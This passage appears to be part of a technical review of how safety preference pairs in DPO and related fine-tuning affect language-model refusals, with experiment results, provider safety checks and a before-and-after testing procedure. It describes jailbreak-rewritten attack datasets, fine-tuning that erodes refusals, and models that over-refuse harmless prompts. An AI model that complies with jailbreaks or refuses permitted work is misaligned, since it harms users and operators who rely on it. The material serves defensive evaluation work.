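Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mixed DPO run learned mainly from the helpfulness data. The data alone can't explain the failure, because IPO, a variant of DPO, did well on the same pairs. IPO trains the log-ratio gap towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger gaps. BFPO, their own method, also uses targets, but sets them according to which responses are safe.

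The first and third rows aren't fully comparable because the helpfulness-only model is Zephyr 7B Beta, an existing public model, whereas the mixed runs included safety data in SFT and updated only some of the weights. The safety data in SFT should have made the mixed DPO model safer, so its low score is harder to explain. That score is good evidence that an even split doesn't guarantee safety, but weaker evidence that the safety pairs themselves caused harm.

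Another experiment compared balanced batches, with equal numbers of safety and helpfulness pairs, to random draws from the combined data. Both methods used a simplified version of BFPO, not DPO. Balanced batches raised harmless answers from 88.8% to 92.9% but lowered the helpfulness score from 15.6 to 12.8. Because the two datasets were the same size, random batches would also have averaged about half safety data. The 4-point safety gain must therefore have come from keeping the proportion steady from batch to batch, unless it was partly chance.

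### Safety data in open DPO recipes

Published recipes use far smaller shares of safety pairs. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese and English reasoning models trained with SFT and then DPO. Safety pairs make up 0.8% of the DPO pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model (1,193 of 154,561) and 0.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model (1,327 of 144,131).

For each prompt, the SFT model wrote four responses and another language model scored them. Safety prompts were scored from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, but only if the highest score was above 3 and the two differed by at least a point. The team also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This rule probably removed many pairs with a one-line refusal and a long harmful answer, leaving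 safety pairs whose responses differ more in content than in length.

The finished models scored about 3.7 out of 5 on AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety test, compared with 3.55 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These scores reflect the whole training process, so they can't separate the effect of the DPO safety pairs from that of SFT, which included training examples from the same safety collection, repeated 16 times.

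The Olmo 3 results are less reassuring, because unsafe answers rose during DPO even though the mix included safety pairs. The listed CoCoNot pairs make up about 1.5% of the total, though the mix for the tested model may have differed. It is unknown whether unsafe answers would have risen more without those pairs.

### A safety stage after helpfulness training

A separate safety stage is convenient because a developer can apply it to a finished model. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared separate stages with a single mixed run. They started with an SFT version of Llama 3 that answered fewer than half of the harmful test prompts safely. They took safety prompts from SafeRLHF and helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2.

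For each prompt, the model wrote 16, 32 or 64 responses, and the team built a pair from them. The ranges below cover all three settings.

| DPO data | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| *None (starting model)* | *46.7%* | *50.0%* |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Both, in separate stages | 97.5–99.8% | 34.4–46.4% |
| Both, in one run | 99.4–99.6% | 53.0–54.4% |

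Helpfulness training alone lowered the model's safety score by 16.7 points under DPO, although the starting model was too unsafe to count as well aligned. Training on helpfulness and safety pairs in separate stages and mixing them together both produced very high safety scores, but mixing preserved more helpfulness at every setting. A final stage with only safety pairs has no data to protect helpfulness, much as a helpfulness stage has none to protect refusals.

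In another experiment, Huang and colleagues tuned the model on UltraFeedback first, then on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs plus up to 5,000 synthetic ones. Each synthetic prompt combined a harmful request with a compatible harmless one. A hypothetical example asks for a week of dinner recipes and a way to slip a sedative into one of them. The best response supplies the recipes and refuses the rest, so refusing the whole prompt is no longer the best answer.

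With the synthetic pairs included, the share of harmless answers stayed above 97%, and the helpfulness win rate rose with the number of pairs, to a high of 73%. Adding pairs also increased the total amount of safety training, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of combined prompts from that of more data. A comparison with an equal number of extra SafeRLHF pairs would have helped separate them.

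Smaller safety training stages can also work. Zhang and colleagues gave Zephyr 9,000 harmful prompts and kept about 1,500 that drew harmful responses. DPO on the resulting pairs raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 74.4%, and BFPO raised it to 88.8%. Both methods also raised the helpfulness score. Zephyr had learned from general preferences without much safety training, so this stage mostly added safety the model had never had.

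Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started with stronger models, the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. They collected 2,949 harmful requests and rewrote them with about 20 kinds of jailbreak to create a dataset called Egida. Each model answered the training prompts, and every unsafe answer became the rejected response in a pair, with a safe answer from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small as the chosen response. They tested the models on topics and jailbreaks absent from training.

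DPO on all the pairs, about 2,200 to 6,400 per model, reduced the attack success rate by 10% to 30%. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except for Qwen2.5 7B, which kept improving steadily. The team estimated the cost at about $3 for the smaller models and $20 for the larger ones. The amount of data mattered more than the variety of topics and jailbreaks. Model family also mattered more than size. For example, Llama 3.1 8B became safer than Qwen2.5 72B after 1,000 pairs.

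The Egida experiment shows that a short DPO stage can strengthen an aligned model against jailbreaks. Egida is often an appealing template for a repair because its pairs target a model's own failures. But none of the four models had just lost refusals through benign tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same stage would restore a model that had drifted.

### When DPO did nothing and replay made things worse

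In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) tested all three kinds of repair after ordinary domain tuning. The starting models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which refused most harmful requests, and TinyLlama 1B, which refused none. Each went through SFT with LoRA on healthcare, legal or financial data. Half the runs used data with added distractions or contradictions, but these additions made no consistent difference to safety.

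Domain tuning raised ASR in the two aligned models by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was for Gemma on healthcare, from 1.5% to 11.8%. After a scoring flaw was corrected, the repairs changed ASR relative to domain tuning alone as follows.

| Repair | Average change, aligned models | Largest rise in one setting | Average change, TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO afterwards on 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs | −0.1 points | +1.3 points | +0.5 points |
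| SFT on domain data mixed with HH-RLHF chosen responses | +9.6 points | +44.7 points | −5.3 points |
| Adding safety weights to the tuned model | +1.3 points | +5.8 points | −4.1 points |

The result for replay is the most worrying. Replay brought Gemma's ASR on healthcare to about 56%. Its effect also varied widely between runs. Three finance runs that differed only in random seed ended with ASRs of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%.

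The safety data is the most likely cause. The chosen responses in HH-RLHF are mostly helpful answers instead of refusals. The original Gemma already refused nearly everything it should, but when Paramkusham trained it on 10,000 of these responses with no domain data, its ASR rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. The same procedure lowered the ASR of TinyLlama, which had never refused, from 100% to 88%.

The replay runs on law and finance also used more than four times as much domain data as the runs without replay, which could have added to the damage. That can't explain the healthcare result, which was the worst, because both runs used the same 9,502 healthcare examples. However, the healthcare replay run used smaller batches and therefore took more training steps, which may account for part of the difference.

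With DPO, the loss stayed near its starting value of 0.693, and the model ranked the chosen response higher only about 51.5% of the time. Paramkusham points to the low learning rate, the single pass over the data and the decision to sample from all of HH-RLHF instead of its harmlessness pairs. The reference model was also the original chat model, not the domain-tuned one, so DPO measured changes relative to the model before domain training.

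This makes the neutral result weak evidence against DPO as a repair. Bhandari and colleagues did produce a clear preference for safer responses by training on HH-RLHF's safety pairs, so models can learn something about safety from the dataset when the pairs and training settings suit that purpose.

The model also matters, since Gemma lost far more from replay than Llama did. The small number of safety examples is a less convincing explanation on its own, because SFT on as few as 10 restored refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, although that model was larger and the examples were much more clearly about safety. Repeating the Gemma replay runs with the original Gemma's own refusals would show how much of the failure came from the answers it was trained to imitate.

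### What makes a safety pair useful

A preference label records only which of two responses is better, so both responses to a harmful prompt may be unsafe. For example, an annotator may correctly mark vague instructions for a crime as safer than detailed ones. SFT on the vague response trains the model to comply. DPO on the pair trains the model to favour vague compliance over detailed compliance, but the pair contains no refusal to learn from.

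BFPO handles this case by labelling the safety of each response separately. Let $y_h$ be the more helpful response and $y_l$ the less helpful one, and let $s_h$ and $s_l$ be 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. For each pair, BFPO minimizes

$$
\left(\log\rho(y_h)-\log\rho(y_l)-\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^2,
\qquad
t=\frac{3}{2}s_h-\frac{1}{2}s_l-\alpha .
$$

Here $t/\tau$ is the target for the log-ratio gap, $\tau$ sets the scale of the targets, and $\alpha$ shifts all of them up or down. A positive target favours the more helpful response and a negative one favours the other.

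| More helpful response | Less helpful response | $t$ when $\alpha=0$ | $t$ when $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 | −1 |

With no shift, two unsafe responses have a target of 0, so the loss penalises changes in their relative likelihood. With a shift of 0.5, the loss favours the less helpful of the two. The rationale is that harmful advice is worse when it is detailed than when it is useless. The shift raised the share of harmless answers from 92.9% to 95.2%. It changed every target, so its effect on pairs with two unsafe responses may account for only part of this gain. Even with the shift, those pairs give the model no example of a safe response.

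The simpler solution is to require a safe chosen response. Huang and colleagues sampled many answers from the model, then used the highest-scoring safe answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring unsafe answer as the rejected one. If every answer was safe, they used the lowest-scoring safe answer as the rejected response. This may cause likelihood displacement when both responses are refusals.

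A mixed DPO run on existing responses from SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback gave harmless answers 56.2% of the time, while the runs on the model's own selected responses did so over 99% of the time. The weaker run used UltraFeedback for helpfulness and the stronger ones used HelpSteer2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing method. Still, both mixtures used safety prompts from the same collection, and the change in helpfulness data probably doesn't explain all of the 43-point gap.

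Which model generated the responses may matter too. *More is Less* (2025) found that safety DPO worked better when the model being trained generated both responses than when a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, generated the chosen one. Responses from different models can be easy to tell apart by style, so the model being trained may lower the loss by copying the stronger model's style while learning little about which requests to refuse.

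Preference pairs can improve safety even when the chosen and rejected responses come from different models. In Egida, the chosen responses came from Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small and the rejected ones from the model being trained, yet DPO made the trained models more resistant to jailbreaks they had not seen. This may have worked because Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small are not obviously stronger than the models they helped to train. High accuracy on the training pairs could come from style alone, so the practical test is whether the model refuses new harmful requests after training.

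The choice of harmful prompts can also have hard-to-predict effects. Aakanksha and colleagues distinguished harms that people recognize everywhere, such as instructions for building a bomb, from those that depend on local culture or history. After SFT and DPO with a 15% safety share, the models gave harmful answers at the following rates.

| Safety prompts in training | Harmful answers, local harms | Harmful answers, global harms |
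|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms gave the lowest rate for both kinds. Perhaps the model had to rely more on meaning because those prompts contain fewer obvious danger words. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and the advantage was much smaller with SFT alone. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't fill a safety set only with the most blatant requests.

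### The cost in needless refusals

If every chosen response in a safety set is a refusal, a model trained on it can learn to refuse too much. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked for this with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the four models trained on Egida. For Llama 3.1 70B, they rose to over 20% on both the main set and a harder subset after training on nearly 4,000 pairs.

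The difference between models was clearer with larger safety sets, which combined Egida with other data and contained 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B refused as many as 35% of the harmless prompts in the main set and 70% in the harder subset. Qwen2.5 72B showed no comparable rise even with 100,000 pairs.

The team's advice not to mix harmless requests into a safety stage may be reasonable for a short stage, since training on 2,000 pairs achieved most of the safety gain before over-refusal rose in most models. It looks riskier for a long stage, because the model would then train on thousands of pairs that favor refusing and none that favor answering.

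Other measures of helpfulness show a similar pattern, though they don't count needless refusals directly. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, DPO on safety pairs alone reduced the helpfulness score of Zephyr's base model to 4.3, compared with 11.0 for Zephyr itself. A model can lose points on such a test for shorter or duller answers as well as for refusals. Huang and colleagues tried sampling more responses to pure safety prompts, but more than 30% of the model's answers still received the lowest helpfulness grade. This is partly unavoidable when the prompt contains nothing that the model can safely help with.

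The combined prompts were meant to address that limitation. A developer could also add harmless prompts that sound alarming, with helpful answers marked as preferred, but adding such pairs alone has made models less likely to refuse when they should. The same training run would also need matching harmful prompts with refusals preferred, so that the model learns to tell the two apart instead of learning a general habit of answering or refusing.

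### Replaying the model's outputs, or adding weights

Continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without losing old ones, offers a stricter form of replay called Dark Experience Replay (DER). DER saves some earlier examples with the old model's scores for possible next tokens, and later training penalizes the new model for departing from those scores. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared several continual-learning methods during fine-tuning on customers' data and found that DER best protected safety.

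The replay that Paramkusham tested was inspired by DER but used only text, which came from HH-RLHF. That difference may be decisive for an aligned model. Training on saved scores from Gemma would have pushed the tuned model to keep responding as Gemma did, including its 98.5% refusal rate. Training on the HH-RLHF answers pushed it to respond like a different and less cautious assistant, so the procedure didn't replay Gemma's earlier safety behaviour.

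Another way to restore safety is to edit the weights directly. RESTA, a method from Bhardwaj and colleagues, computes a safety vector, a set of weight changes associated with safer behaviour, and adds it to a model after fine-tuning. Paramkusham cites RESTA as restoring much of a compromised model's safety. Once the vector exists, adding it requires no training, unlike another round of DPO. The Safety Direction Adapter described earlier is a related edit.

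The small-model study used a similar method with a vector learned from HH-RLHF. This had little effect on safety, raising ASR in the aligned models by 1.3 points, but it lowered Gemma's score on truthfulness questions by about 4 points. An earlier version of the merge had raised ASR in the aligned models by 9.1 points, only because it combined the two sets of LoRA matrices differently.

A LoRA update is a product of two matrices, $BA$. To add half of a safety update to a domain update, the merge should compute $B_dA_d + 0.5\,B_sA_s$, where $d$ stands for domain and $s$ for safety. The earlier version added the matrices separately and then multiplied them:

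$$
(B_d+0.5B_s)(A_d+0.5A_s)
=B_dA_d+0.5(B_dA_s+B_sA_d)+0.25B_sA_s .
$$

Scaling and adding the factors before multiplying them gives the safety update half its intended weight and adds cross terms that belong to neither update. With single numbers in place of matrices, $B_d=2$, $A_d=3$, $B_s=1$ and $A_s=4$, and a safety weight of 0.5, the correct total is $2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 \times 4 = 8$, while the faulty total is $(2 + 0.5 \times 1)(3 + 0.5 \times 4) = 12.5$. The earlier merge also left out part of the safety update. A merge may therefore fail because of an arithmetic error, and even a correct merge can't be better than the safety data used to compute its vector.

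### How much safety data is enough

No study has established a minimum share of safety pairs that preserves an aligned model's refusals during benign preference tuning. In the available results, safety doesn't rise steadily with the share.

| Work | Training | Safety examples | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 8B model | DPO, same run | 1,193 | 0.8% | Final safety score of about 3.7 out of 5 |
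| Olmo 3 7B | DPO, same run | About 2,200 | About 1.5% | Unsafe answers rose by 2.3 and 4.1 points |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | SFT, then DPO | 5,457 | 15% | Harmful answers fell from 31.3% to 14.2% |
| Paramkusham, Gemma on healthcare | Replay by SFT | 4,072 | 30% | ASR 44.7 points higher than without replay |
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO, same run | 30,000 | 50% | 39.7% harmless answers |
| Huang and colleagues, existing responses | DPO, same run | About 10,000 | About 50% | Harmless answers rose from 46.7% to 56.2% |

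A simple calculation shows why one percentage can't suit every dataset. Suppose each harmless pair lowers the log-odds of refusing a harmful request by $a$ on average, and each safety pair raises them by $b$. Refusals hold steady when the safety share $p$ satisfies

$$
pb=(1-p)a,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
p=\frac{a}{a+b}.
$$

Safety pairs need to make up about 2% of the mix if each has 50 times the effect of a harmless pair, and about 17% if each has five times the effect. If they don't strengthen refusals at all, because both responses comply or the chosen answers are mostly ordinary help, no share will work. In practice, the effects also change during training, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model has learned to separate.

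The number of safety pairs may be a better starting point than their share when deciding how many to mix in. Egida achieved most of its gains with about 2,000, and Zephyr's later stage used about 1,500. Those runs had no harmless pairs to counteract the safety training, so a long helpfulness run could need more. A developer could hold the harmless pairs fixed, add 0, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 checked safety pairs in separate runs, and choose the smallest number that keeps both ASR and needless refusals near their starting levels.

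## Commercial tuning services and testing a tuned model

Several companies will run DPO on a customer's preference pairs, but their documented safety checks differ. OpenAI and Microsoft describe tests that can keep a tuned model out of use. The preference-tuning guides from Google and from Together AI, which hosts open models, describe no such tests. A model that passes a provider's test is within that provider's limits but may still be less safe than it was before tuning. A customer has to test both versions to find out, and small scoring errors can invalidate the comparison.

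### A brand-voice job at OpenAI

To tune a model with DPO, an OpenAI customer uploads a file of preference pairs and either sets beta between 0 and 2 or lets the platform choose it. When training ends, the customer can query the new model on OpenAI's servers but doesn't receive its weights. Without the weights, the customer can't compute gradient scores or use internal probes, and can detect drift only from the model's answers.

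OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) includes a worked example for a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp, that wants a warmer support assistant. GPT-4.1 mini expands ten customer-service questions into 500 prompts and answers each one twice, first as an extremely friendly agent and then as a terse one with no empathy. DPO training then runs for two passes over 400 of the pairs. GPT-4.1 rates the warmth of the model's answers to held-out questions from 0 to 4, before and after tuning. The untuned model averaged about 2.5.

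The example uses a beta of 0.1, although OpenAI suggests starting at about 1. At 0.1, a pair's log-ratio gap must be ten times as large as at 1 to reach the same loss.

The scoring covers only tone, and every test prompt is a customer-service question, so the tuned model could have started helping with fraud without any effect on its score. Adding a few hundred harmful requests to both rounds of scoring would have tested whether brand-voice DPO made the model less safe.

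### What OpenAI's safety check covers

After each tuning job, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories. They cover hate, harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm, illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks its policies, with some split in two. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. It also tells customers to run their own evaluations.

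That advice matters because a threshold doesn't measure change. OpenAI's guide doesn't give its limits, but suppose the limit in one category were 5%. A model whose failure rate rose eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%, would still pass. A model that had begun to refuse everything would also pass, because none of the 13 categories covers over-refusal.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used the service to run SFT on GPT-4o mini with Alpaca and Dolly. The same versions of these datasets, without safety questions, had made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less safe in 2023. The tuned GPT-4o mini models answered fewer harmful requests on average than the original, but results varied widely between runs.

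Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added protections. A pass-or-fail test can't improve the models it passes, so any protection that made these models safer must have acted during training or when they answered. Any such protection was incomplete, since when the tuned models did respond to hate-speech prompts, some of their text was more toxic than anything the original model had written. Hahm and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini completed harmful agent tasks more often after SFT on harmless coding tasks.

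### The service is closing

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists three steps in the closure of its tuning service. Organizations that had never tuned a model lost the ability to create tuning jobs on May 7, 2026. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

Tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14, 2027, so a customer who tuned either one on the last permitted day could use it for eight days. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, which the Good Vibes example used for scoring, to shut down on November 30, 2026. Customers who want to compare models before and after tuning now need other tools.

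### DPO at other providers

| Provider | Models with documented DPO | Safety check in the tuning documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Test of the tuned model in 13 categories |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family | Filter on training data, then a test of the tuned model |
| Google | Gemini Flash models, including 2.5 and 3.5 | None described |
| Together AI | Open models, such as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None described |

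Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists DPO only for OpenAI's models. The open models on the same service, including Llama 3.3 70B, support only SFT. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, a filter checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds too much. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers in the same four areas are too common. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed.

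The four areas don't include malware or fraud, two of the subjects on which Qi and colleagues found tuned models consistently less safe. Microsoft lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 in its description of the checks, but not GPT-4.1. The checks probably cover GPT-4.1 too, since the general tuning guide mentions safety evaluations for any OpenAI model whose training a customer pauses.

New customers may no longer have access to this service. By mid-2026, Microsoft had published a schedule to end training on GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models for new customers when the base models retired that October. Existing customers could keep tuning until at least April 2027. If Microsoft has kept to that schedule, the only ones of these four providers still available to new customers are the two whose guides describe no safety test.

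Google announced DPO for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite in *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, and the code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. The recommended range for beta is 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.01, a pair's log-ratio gap must be ten times as large as at 0.1 to reach the same loss. The service reports only the preference loss on the training pairs and on any validation pairs the customer supplies, and neither figure covers harmful requests.

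Google may run tests that it doesn't document. The protections Google Cloud describes, such as content filters and system instructions, work while a model is in use. They can stop a harmful answer from reaching a user, but they don't measure how tuning changed the model.

Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* gives a default beta of 0.1. The service reports more metrics than Google's, including how far the model has moved from the reference model and separate log-probabilities for preferred and non-preferred responses. A customer could use these to spot likelihood displacement. One option adds an SFT term that works against this displacement, and another removes the reference model.

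Providers' guidance on data and training order affects the risk of drift. Microsoft's *Direct preference optimization (preview)* notes that many customers already have preference data from user logs and A/B tests. Such data could contain votes against warranted refusals, as Chatbot Arena's did. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, as OpenAI does, and Together AI recommends it for data unlike what the model has seen before. The evidence on drift from SFT therefore applies directly to customers who follow this advice.

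### Why a data filter can't measure drift

A filter on training data can find openly harmful text and stop a customer from training on it by accident. It can't measure drift, because drift depends on the model as well as the data. A filter would have given the same result for all seven models that Cao and colleagues tuned on school mathematics, although refusals weakened sharply in only one. It would also give the same result for two runs of a single model that differed only in their random seed.

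Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so a clean result from the filter isn't evidence that the tuned model will be safe. Better measures, such as gradient scores, take the model into account, but they only predict what training will do. Measuring drift requires testing the model before and after tuning.

### An error that looked like a collapse

Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry, but". The original scoring program recognized only straight apostrophes, so if a model wrote "I can't" with a curly one, the program could miss the refusal and count the answer as a successful attack. The table shows the effect for Llama 3.2 1B.

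| | ASR, original scoring | ASR, corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| After SFT on legal data | 70.2% | 10.2% |
| Change | +57.2 points | +1.7 points |

The first version of the paper reported this as a collapse in safety, but nearly all of the apparent drop came from punctuation that caused the scoring program to miss refusals. The program missed about 9 refusals in the original model's 200 answers and about 120 in the tuned model's answers. Using the same prompts and scoring for both models did not cancel the error, because tuning had changed how the model wrote its refusals.

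Even with the apostrophes corrected, keyword scoring still counts any answer without a listed phrase, including nonsense, as a success for the attacker, and it can still miss a refusal worded in an unusual way.

### When GPT-4 and people disagree

A language model can judge meaning instead of matching phrases, but it also makes mistakes. Aakanksha and colleagues asked native speakers of six languages to check GPT-4's judgments of four versions of their model.

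| Version | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people | Agreement on individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| SFT on preferred responses | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

GPT-4 ranked the four versions in the same order as the human raters, so it was reasonably reliable for comparing their safety. Its ratings were a poor measure of how safe each version was. A judge that called every answer harmless would have agreed with the human raters on 69.5% of the answers in the last row, only about ten percentage points less than GPT-4 did, although the paper describes GPT-4's agreement with them as high.

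The table also allows a rough estimate of how many harmful answers GPT-4 did not flag. In the last row, its labels differed from people's on 20.3% of answers, and people flagged 16.1 percentage points more answers than GPT-4 did. Answers that only people flagged therefore make up about 18.2% of the total, and answers that only GPT-4 flagged about 2.1%. GPT-4 flagged about 40% of the answers that people considered harmful. The same calculation gives about 48% for the starting model.

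That difference makes it hard to correct the scores afterwards. If a judge catches a share $c$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, then the true rate of harm $p$ follows from the measured rate $q$:

$$
q = cp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{c-f}.
$$

For the starting model, $c$ is about 0.479 and $f$ about 0.084. Someone who had checked GPT-4 only on that model might use these values to correct the 14.4% in the last row, and would get $(0.144-0.084)/(0.479-0.084)$, or about 15%, which is half the rate that people found. These figures are approximate because GPT-4's rates are averages over several samples of answers, but they still show that a judge needs to be checked on the tuned model's answers as well as the original's.

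### Variation between runs

Even a perfect judge would give different results for models tuned in the same way. Fraser and colleagues applied SFT with LoRA to Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using Alpaca and Dolly, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They measured the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. After four passes over Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in random seed fulfilled 73% and 82%, a difference of about 40 requests.

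Testing the same model twice also gave different results when it chose its words partly at random, as chat products usually do. Results generally varied more for tuned models than for untuned ones. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one tuned Llama model criticized the user in one test and wrote racist abuse in another. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average rate but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

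The team describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the plain pretrained versions, so the increases it measured after tuning may not mean that the models lost refusals they had been trained to give. This doesn't affect the lesson about variation.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues also had Llama answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then tuned it on its own answers. It fulfilled a far smaller share of unsafe requests than after tuning on the original answers. The tuning procedure was the same in both cases, so most of the increase seen with the original answers came from their content or format.

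### A before-and-after test

A customer can avoid most of these errors with a fixed set of prompts and some human checking. Google Cloud recommends using separate harmful and benign test sets to check its filters, and the same split works for testing a tuned model. The sizes below are suggestions.

| Prompts | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests from many categories | 400 | ASR |
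| 100 of those requests, each in five jailbreak forms | 500 | ASR under jailbreaks |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 250 | Over-refusal |
| Ordinary requests from the customer's own field | 200 | Whether tuning achieved its purpose |

SORRY-Bench could supply the prompts for the first row, and XSTest's safe prompts could be used for the third. If users write in several languages, the harmful requests should cover every language, since safety can weaken in one and not another. None of the prompts should appear in the training data. An agent also needs tasks that test its actions.

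Microsoft offers an automated evaluation in which one model attacks an application and another labels the answers. This can help find weaknesses, but comparing the model before and after tuning requires running the same attacks on both versions, so the customer should save the prompts from the first run and reuse them.

Before training starts, the customer should run all the test prompts on the original model and decide how large a rise in ASR would stop the release. The system prompt, temperature and answer length should match the finished product. If the temperature is above 0, each prompt needs several answers. Where the provider allows it, testing with content filters off shows how the model itself changed, and testing with them on shows what users would see. If training consists of SFT and then DPO, testing the model in between shows which stage made it less safe.

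It's also worth asking the provider for permission to run the harmful prompts. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of SORRY-Bench's questions on that subject. The researchers dropped ten questions, leaving 430.

A language model can do the first round of judging. For each version of the model being tested, people should then label every answer the judge flags and a random 100 that it doesn't. They shouldn't know which version wrote each answer. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 400 answers and people confirm that 15 are harmful. If they also find 2 harmful answers among the 100 unflagged ones, the estimated total is $15 + 380 \times 0.02 = 22.6$, for an ASR of about 5.7%. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, so a close decision would justify labelling more of the unflagged answers.

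Both versions answer the same prompts, so the comparison can focus on the prompts where the outcome changed. Suppose that, with one answer per prompt, the original model complies with 8 of the 400 plain requests and the tuned model with 24. If 20 requests went from refused to answered and 4 went the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 650 tries. A split of 11 to 9 would be no evidence of drift.

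Results for categories with few test requests need more caution. If a model gives no harmful answers to 30 malware requests, its true rate of harmful answers to such requests could still be almost 10%. If it gives none to 100 requests, the rate is probably below 3%. A customer whose product writes code should therefore add malware requests to the test instead of relying on the overall score.

A customer deciding whether to release a particular model should test that exact model, because another run with the same settings may behave differently. To decide whether a dataset or a value of beta is safe to use again, they need several runs. If ASR has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 10 points with three runs and about 5 with five.

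If the provider retires the base model and the customer tunes its replacement on the same pairs, the old results no longer apply. The customer has to repeat the comparison, using the untuned replacement as the baseline.
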